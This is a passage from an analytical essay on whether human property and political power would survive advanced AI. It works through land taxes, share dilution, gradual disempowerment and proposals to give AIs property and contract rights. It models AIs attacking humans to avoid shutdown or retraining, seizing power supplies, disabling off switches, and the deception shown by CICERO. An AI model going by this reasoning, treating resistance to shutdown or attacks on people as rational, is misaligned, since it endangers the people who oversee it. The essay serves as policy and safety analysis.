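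Modern owners face milder versions of the same risk. Suppose a woman owns a house and land worth $300,000 and pays a property tax of 1 percent, or $3,000 a year. If machines bid the price up a hundredfold, her tax will rise to $300,000 a year without any change in the law. She could sell for $30 million, but if all land has risen as much, that will only buy her the same amount of land with the same tax. To stay, she has to use the land as profitably as a machine would, or rent most of it to one.

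Inflation mainly hurts people who are owed fixed sums. In November 1923 a loaf of bread in Germany cost about 200 billion marks. People who had put their savings into government bonds had lost them, while owners of farms and factories still had their property. If machines controlled the currency, people on fixed pensions would be as vulnerable as those bondholders. People who owned shares would be safer, which is one reason to prefer the diversified holdings that Hanson recommended in 1994.

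Shares carry a different risk, dilution. Suppose a company's directors double the number of shares every year and give the new ones to the AIs that run it. An owner who starts with 1 percent will have about a thousandth of that after ten years. Even if the company grew by 45 percent a year, as the economy does in Hanson's 1998 model, her stake would lose more than a quarter of its value each year. Courts now limit this kind of dilution, and she would depend on them to keep doing so.

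Hanson acknowledged that the old already lose income to the young in several ways, including taxes and hyperinflation. He could add that machines would also own land, bonds and shares, and would resist laws that made such property unsafe. That is a good reason to expect them to oppose a tax or devaluation that falls on everyone, but a weaker reason to expect them to oppose a rule that mostly hurts humans, such as a tax on idle land or a tax that exempts whatever an owner reinvests.

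Keeping their shares might not be enough for owners who lost control of the companies. Slate Star Codex's *Ascended Economy?* (2016) imagines an economy in which algorithms run the firms, the banks and the investment funds. The essay argues that people would probably still be the "stockholders of last resort", because human investors had to pay for the first companies, which then invested in others. But there might be a hundred layers of companies between a person and a mine, each slightly misinterpreting the instructions from the layer before it. If every layer passed on 99 percent of its instructions correctly, only about 37 percent would still be correct after the last layer.

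The essay also warns that a company built to maximize shareholder value might harm its own shareholders, since its goal doesn't include keeping them alive. In its most hopeful scenario, which is close to Hanson's, such companies might set up a rule of law among themselves to protect economic growth, though the essay leaves open whether that law would cover people.

### Governments that don't need their citizens

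The state runs the courts, tax offices and police, so the safety of human property depends on whom the state serves. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their societies without any AI planning a takeover. Governments and companies serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need human workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, governments and companies lose less by ignoring what people want, and competition pushes them to replace people even if their leaders would prefer not to.

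Workers who lose economic power can then lose political power too. A company that no longer needs workers can spend its profits on lobbying, and a government that depends on the company for revenue has reason to listen. If a government raises $70 of every $100 in revenue from workers, a strike by a tenth of them would cost it $7. If AI companies later pay $98 of every $100, losing every human worker would cost the government only $2, while a single large company could cost it far more by moving abroad. Korinek and Lockwood's plan to tax AI capital would give governments the money to support people, but it would also make governments depend on whoever controls that capital.

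Some governments already rely on oil revenue instead of their citizens' work. Norway puts much of its oil income into a public fund, but its voters controlled parliament long before anyone found the oil. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut the payment to $1,022 a person, about half what the usual formula would have given, and the state's supreme court ruled the next year that residents had no right to the rest. A benefit set by law, like this dividend, is easier to reduce than a share that residents own. The cut happened even though Alaskans could still vote the governor out, and he later lost office.

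In a comment on the paper, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, said he thought this kind of failure was implausible if developers could make each AI do what they intended without much extra cost. He was more worried that a few people would use AI to seize power. An owner with a loyal AI could have it vote her shares, read every proposed law and warn her when a tax threatened her savings. She could then deal with the hundred layers of companies better than shareholders can now.

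But loyal AIs would help each owner only in proportion to what she could spend on them. If people held 2 percent of the world's wealth and influence depended on spending, they would have about 2 percent of the influence. To have more, they would need votes, or laws that wealth couldn't change. And if AIs weren't reliably loyal, owners would be trusting their property to the machines they most needed protection from.

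Some evidence suggests that rights can outlast the need that produced them. Many rich democracies have stopped drafting young men into their armies, and the men have kept the vote. The same countries spend heavily on retired people. Still, most of the population works and pays taxes, and soldiers and police officers are citizens too. No country has yet lost all of these conditions at once, so we don't know whether rights would survive that.

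In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued that nineteenth-century elites gave the poor the vote to make a promise to share wealth last. In their account, elites facing the threat of revolution could have simply offered to share their wealth, but the poor had no reason to believe the offer would outlive the crisis. The vote let the poor defend the bargain themselves after the threat had passed.

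Hanson's 2012 proposal to entrench retirement contracts and bequests has a similar purpose. People could go further and use their current power to demand a veto over changes to property law, or a fixed number of seats in the body that makes it. In Acemoglu and Robinson's account, the poor were still useful to their employers after they got the vote, and could still have rebelled. Humans who were no longer useful to the machines and couldn't rebel would keep their veto only if the machines wanted them to.

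## The case for giving AIs property and contract rights

Machines might want to keep the laws that protect people if the same laws protected machines. Hanson hinted at this in 1994, when he warned against owning uploads as people own software. The fullest argument for it is *AI Rights for Human Safety* (*Virginia Law Review*, 2026), by Peter Salib, who teaches law at the University of Houston, and Simon Goldstein, who teaches philosophy at the University of Hong Kong. They want AIs to be able to make contracts, own property and sue over damage, so that AIs would have something to lose by going to war with people.

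Their argument concerns AIs with what they call moderate power, which people can't reliably control but which can't be sure of winning a war against humans. They also assume that these AIs plan ahead and have somewhat different goals from their owners.

### Why each side would attack

At present an AI is the property of the company that made it. Salib and Goldstein point out that an AI whose goals overlap with the company's by 40 percent is worth much less than a replacement whose goals overlap by 80 percent, so the company has good reason to switch off or retrain the first one. The AI can't pursue its own goals in its spare time, because the company owns all of its time and everything it earns. If it resists, the police and the courts will take the company's side. The company benefits from switching it off, but everyone shares the risk that it will fight back. Threatening the AI with further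 punishment does little to deter it, since it already expects to lose everything.

They model this as a game in which each side either attacks the other or leaves it alone. People can attack by switching the AIs off, and AIs can attack by doing anything that permanently stops people from pursuing their goals. The numbers measure how well each side achieves its goals.

| | People attack | People leave AIs alone |
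|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, people 0 |
| AIs leave people alone | AIs 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If people attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If people leave them alone, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Attacking is better for the AIs either way, and people face the same payoffs. In this prisoner's dilemma, both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, though each would have got 3,000 if both had held back.

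The result depends on the ranking of the payoffs, not their exact values. For example, if a surprise attack were worth 2,500 instead of 5,000, each side would hold back as long as it expected the other to do the same. Salib and Goldstein accept that other models are possible and chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest kind of conflict to escape.

### Why protection from harm falls short

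A simpler reform would forbid people from deleting AIs or changing their goals, but still let companies make them work. Salib and Goldstein suppose that under this reform, an obedient AI would get 1,500 units and people would get 3,500.

| | People exploit AIs | People leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, people 0 |
| AIs obey | AIs 1,500, people 3,500 | 3,000 each |

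Now AIs that expect to be exploited do better by obeying than by fighting, and people do better by exploiting obedient AIs than by leaving them alone. This keeps the peace, but kinder treatment could end it. If people let the AIs pursue their own goals, the AIs could get a payoff of 5,000 by attacking instead of 3,000 by obeying.

The peace is also fragile. Suppose a surprise attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000. The AIs still need more than 1,000 to obey, and people still need more than 3,000 to prefer exploiting them. Together they need more than 4,000, so no division of the 3,999 can satisfy both.

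Even where the payoffs favor cooperation, the AIs may not believe that people will keep their promise. Everything the AIs gain from this kind of right comes out of what people could otherwise have had, so people will be tempted to revoke it. This is a version of the commitment problem.

### Many small deals

Salib and Goldstein rely on ordinary deals that a court can enforce to keep humans and AIs from fighting. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time to spend on a project of its own. A contract not to fight wouldn't work, because a side that broke it and won would leave no court to hear the case.

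Suppose each side has 1 unit without a deal and 3 with one. Without a court, a buyer who takes the goods and doesn't pay ends up with 5 and leaves the seller with nothing, so nobody risks trading. If the seller can sue, that buyer has to pay damages and legal costs and ends up with 2, so both sides do better to keep the deal.

An AI needs property rights and the right to sue over damage to benefit from the right to make contracts. Without property rights, its owner could take its earnings. Without the right to sue, people could threaten to smash its computers unless it accepted their terms. Corporations already have all three rights, although they aren't human and pursue goals of their own.

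Some AI systems already make and break promises when nobody enforces them. CICERO, Meta's program for playing the strategy game Diplomacy, plays better than the average human partly because it persuades people to form alliances and then betrays them. The game has no way to enforce promises, and every game ends, so a player has little to fear from breaking a promise in the last few turns. CICERO's behavior is a reason not to rely on an AI's word alone, but it doesn't show how an AI would behave if the people it betrayed could sue.

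In a 2025 podcast interview, *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, Filan asked whether reputation could replace contracts. An airline that cheats a passenger has to worry that he will tell others. Salib thought reputation works best among people who deal with each other often, and that a large economy also needs courts so that strangers can trust each other. Even an AI with an excellent reputation would have no remedy if its owner emptied its account.

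### How many deals are enough

Each side gains far less from a single deal than from a successful attack, but they can keep trading only if neither attacks. Salib and Goldstein calculate that, at 3 units a deal, each side will have earned more than 5,000 units after 1,667 deals, at which point peace is worth more than a surprise attack.

This calculation assumes that an attacker ends up with 5,000 in total, however much it has already earned from trade. An AI that had earned 5,001 might well keep most of it after a successful attack, so it would care only about future deals. If both sides knew that only 1,666 deals remained, worth 4,998 in total, a surprise attack would be worth more. Each side would then want to attack slightly before the other, and by the same reasoning slightly before that, back to the first day. Salib and Goldstein's argument therefore requires that trade have no known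 end.

They also ignore impatience, saying that it would generally just increase the number of deals required. That is true only for very patient traders. If each deal is worth 0.05 percent less than the one before, an endless series of deals is worth 6,000, which is more than an attack is worth. If each is worth 0.1 percent less, the series is worth only 3,000, and no number of deals is enough. Trade is worth more than an attack only if the discount is below 0.06 percent per deal. That limit is about 20 percent a year for an AI that makes one deal a day, but only about 0.7 percent a year for one that makes a deal a month. Any chance that trade will stop, such as because a newer AI takes the customers, has the same effect as impatience.

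Peace also depends on trust. Even when trade is worth more than a surprise attack, a side that expects to be attacked does better to attack as well, since it then gets 1,000 instead of nothing. If future trade is worth 5,001, each side should keep the peace only when it is at least 99.9 percent sure that the other will. If future trade is worth 10,000, a chance of about 17 percent is enough. Valuable trade therefore also lets the two sides keep the peace while they still distrust each other.

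For this reason, Salib and Goldstein would grant the rights as soon as AIs can use them to their own benefit, before the AIs are dangerous. People could exploit AIs that weak, so choosing to grant them rights instead would be a convincing sign that people intended to cooperate later.

Proponents cite studies of people to support the link between trade and peace. Hindus and Muslims have less conflict today in Indian cities where they have long traded with each other. In a randomized trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. These results make it plausible that trade changes how people treat their rivals, but they may not carry over to AIs. The AIs in the model keep the peace purely out of self-interest, while the Israeli voters may also have come to see the other side differently.

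### How long people would have something to sell

AIs will want to keep trading with people only while people can offer them something. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that people could sell resources, but think this would protect them only until they had sold what the AIs wanted, after which peace would depend on human labor. Their view is too pessimistic if people rent out their land instead of selling it.

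To show how human labor might keep its value, they imagine an AI that wants to find as many prime numbers as possible. It is better than people at everything, including looking after its own computers. But there are infinitely many primes, so every chip it uses to steer a repair robot is one it can't use to search for them. It might do better to hire people for the repairs and pay them with something it can easily produce, such as a vaccine formula.

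An AI that is short of chips has reason to hire people for work such as repairs, because people don't need chips to live. If it is short of energy, hiring people is wasteful, since the AI can do the repairs with less energy than it takes to keep a person alive. Salib and Goldstein say that such an AI would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let people starve. They hope a capable AI would invent something like fusion power and become short of chips again. But it could then build more chips, which would need more power, so the shortage of chips may not last.

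They also argue that trade can become more valuable as AIs improve, because an AI gives up more each time it does a chore. But trade doesn't become more attractive compared with seizure, whether the AI improves only at its main work or at chores too. In the earlier example, buying two meals saved the AI 2.4 minutes of cooking, while seizing the cook's kitchen gave it six extra minutes of work an hour. If the AI becomes ten times as good at designing but no better at cooking, both gains are worth ten times as many designs, so seizing the kitchen is still worth more. If it also becomes ten times as good at cooking, buying two meals saves it only 14 seconds, while the kitchen still gives it six minutes an hour.

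David Duvenaud, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that comparative advantage would in principle keep people employable at some wage, but that this argument breaks down. Filan suggested to Salib that it could fail because the wage might be too low to live on, or because explaining a job to a human might take an AI more work than doing it. Salib agreed that both could happen. He said that if far too many people could do the work AIs wanted, wages would fall to almost nothing and "everybody dies".

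Salib thought his proposal could still work as long as neither side could see that trade was about to end. He also said that a period of peaceful trade would give people time to shape what came next. For instance, people could grant the first AIs their rights on condition that they accepted rules to slow AI progress. The AIs might have their own reason to agree, because newer AIs would compete with them for chips and customers.

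### Owners who no longer work

In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi argues that AIs with property would not rob people, even if people produced nothing, because the AIs would fear being robbed next. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI developers.

He asks why the other 49 American states don't take Alaska's wealth, which is worth about $1 trillion. They could amend the constitution to make it legal, and they would easily win a war. He thinks the main reason is that people everywhere else would lose confidence that their own property was safe and stop investing. As an example of what can follow, he describes Russia after the 1917 revolution, when the Bolsheviks took over industry and requisitioned crops. On AXRP, he said that industrial output fell by 80 percent, the grain harvest fell by 40 percent, and Moscow and Petrograd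 lost almost 60 percent of their people.

Russia was also fighting a civil war, which accounts for some of the collapse. More importantly, the Bolsheviks were taking property from the people who ran the farms and factories. If AIs robbed people who did no work, production would continue unless the AIs became afraid for their own property. Filan raised this objection on AXRP. He thought AIs could draw an obvious line between people who were still useful and people who weren't, and rob only the second group.

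Assadi answered that every AI might eventually stop being useful. Today's best AIs will become obsolete one day, and by then they may own a great deal, so they would not want a rule that lets others take the property of anyone who is no longer useful.

This improves on the earlier argument from precedent. In the example with four groups of machines, the strongest group never objected to robbing people, because it would never be the next target. If newer AIs keep arriving, it will eventually become one. The group had 40 units and stood to gain 2 from the robbery, so a 5 percent chance of later losing everything because of the robbery would be enough to deter it. If that loss were twenty years away and the group discounted the future at 5 percent a year, the chance would have to be about 13 percent.

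Assadi also considered that upgrades might save AIs from becoming obsolete, and asked why people couldn't then be upgraded too. Filan thought AIs would be easier to upgrade, since engineers can keep a record of an AI's training and examine each of its artificial neurons. Assadi replied that an uploaded person would have similar advantages. That would help people who were willing to be uploaded, but the others would still have to rely on the AIs' fear of becoming obsolete.

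*The case for AI property rights* considers three ways in which AIs could abandon human property without endangering their own:

- **A single AI could take over.** It would have no other AIs to worry about. Assadi puts the chance of an explosive improvement in AI software at 5 to 10 percent, partly because such an explosion would have to happen without many new chips or much new outside data.
- **AIs could become so good at acting together that they no longer needed property rules.** Assadi thinks they will still hide information and struggle to make binding promises, since even an AI that shares its code can't easily show what its neural network will do. They might jointly build another AI to enforce an agreement, but one of them could hide a flaw in it.
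- **AIs could respect only one another's property.** Assadi thinks that denying them rights makes this more likely, because it gives every AI the same grievance against people. He compares it to slave revolts, which sometimes ended in the massacre of free people.

Some of Assadi's evidence for gradual change dated quickly, such as his remark that AIs couldn't yet fully replace even junior programmers. His case also depends on AIs joining the economy early enough to come to rely on its laws. He admits that the British seem to have gained by taking everything when they colonized Tasmania. The Tasmanians had lived in isolation for thousands of years and, in his account, had no authorities the settlers could negotiate with. Assadi expects AIs to treat people that badly only if a powerful society of AIs appears suddenly, with no ties to human society.

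### Giving a rival the means to win

*Consider granting AIs freedom*, an essay about letting AIs own themselves and sign contracts, concedes that this looks risky when the AIs have already shown signs of having different goals from people. One danger is that they would use what they earn from trade to prepare for war. Filan imagined paying an AI in advance with computer chips, which it then used to become better at fighting. Salib said people should be "medium worried" about this.

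Salib and Goldstein reply that war is almost certain without rights, so rights can at worst delay it. They accept that the delay could be disastrous if an AI used it to become unbeatable. Much of the case for rights depends on how badly things would go without them. Suppose war is certain without rights, and people would have an even chance of winning it. Rights then improve people's chance of surviving as long as the risk of an AI becoming unbeatable and attacking stays below 50 percent. But if close monitoring could keep the chance of war down to 20 percent without rights, people would already have a 90 percent chance of surviving, and rights would help only if the risk they created was below 10 percent.

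To reduce the risk, Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights. The law could forbid AIs to improve themselves without human oversight or to buy weapons and political influence, and could require them to report how they used their computing power. AIs would have no right to privacy or to unlimited copying. Courts could fine AIs that broke the rules, which they can't do while AIs own nothing. The fine would depend on how much the violation helped the AI gain power, even if it had done no harm yet. These measures would work only while the courts were strong enough to collect the fines.

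People could also reduce the expected payoff of an attack. An off switch that worked three times in ten would cut the expected value of a surprise attack from 5,000 to 3,500, if the AIs got nothing whenever it worked. Salib and Goldstein also suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if AIs took over, since losing the chips would hurt AIs more than it would hurt people. The AIs would have a strong reason to disable either device first, so people would have to keep them from finding out how.

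Salib and Goldstein concede that rights would make no difference against an AI that could win a war while losing almost nothing: "We are dead either way." They think that only an extraordinarily powerful AI could do this. But to prefer war, an AI only needs to gain more from it than it loses, and that could happen much sooner if people owned a lot and had little to sell.

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio warned in the *Guardian* that giving AIs rights would eventually mean that "we're not allowed to shut them down". *Thanks to Rights-Balancing, We Don't Need to Choose* replies that human rights law has always balanced one group's rights against another's. Salib told Filan that shutdown could remain the most extreme punishment, with fines and other penalties below it. An AI could accept this if it trusted the courts to shut down only AIs that had done serious harm. But a court case takes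 time, and people might need to stop a dangerous AI before they could prove anything against it.

Salib and Goldstein think that people would unite to take away AIs' rights after a frightening attack. That is some comfort to people who worry about granting rights too early, but it also gives law-abiding AIs a reason to doubt that their rights are secure, since they could lose them because of what other AIs did.

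### Who would pay for the rights

Companies might not build AIs that could leave and work for someone else. Filan compared letting AIs leave to requiring companies to publish their AI models for anyone to use, which would remove much of the reason to pay for building them, even though it sounds like a way to spread AI. Salib suggested that an AI could owe its maker 15 or 20 percent of its revenue until investors had made a hundred times what they put in. At 20 percent, an AI that cost $1 billion to build would have to bring in $5 billion to repay its cost and $500 billion to clear the full debt. Salib acknowledged that this charge would make some deals between people and AIs unprofitable, and so make peace slightly less valuable.

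Assadi thinks the loss of control could be useful. According to *The case for AI property rights*, a company that had to pay its AIs wages could recover its costs only by training AIs that wanted to pay it back, so it would have a stronger commercial reason to give them the right goals. But an AI that handed over everything it earned would have no property to lose. The fear of losing property would restrain only AIs that kept some of their wages, and companies would try to build as few of those as possible.

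The law would also have to decide who had earned the money. Filan asked whether one AI is a set of trained weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, or whether each conversation with those weights is a separate AI. If a copy signs a contract and then stops running, the other side needs to know whom to sue. Salib would choose whichever answer works in practice, as the law does when it treats thousands of employees and shareholders as a single company. He thought it mattered whether the copies had the same goals, and agreed with Filan that it also mattered whether they could communicate.

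People who lived on income from capital would lose something too. Hanson expected them to grow rich partly by owning machines, but under Assadi's proposal they could own the companies that make AIs but not the AIs. Suppose total income is 100 units a year. AIs earn 25 as wages and save all of it, while people receive the other 75 and save a third. Each side then adds 25 units to its capital that year, even though the AIs started with none. Once the AIs earn income from their savings and save that as well, they will add more each year than people do. People could keep getting richer, but they would own a shrinking share of the economy even if no one broke a contract or took their property.
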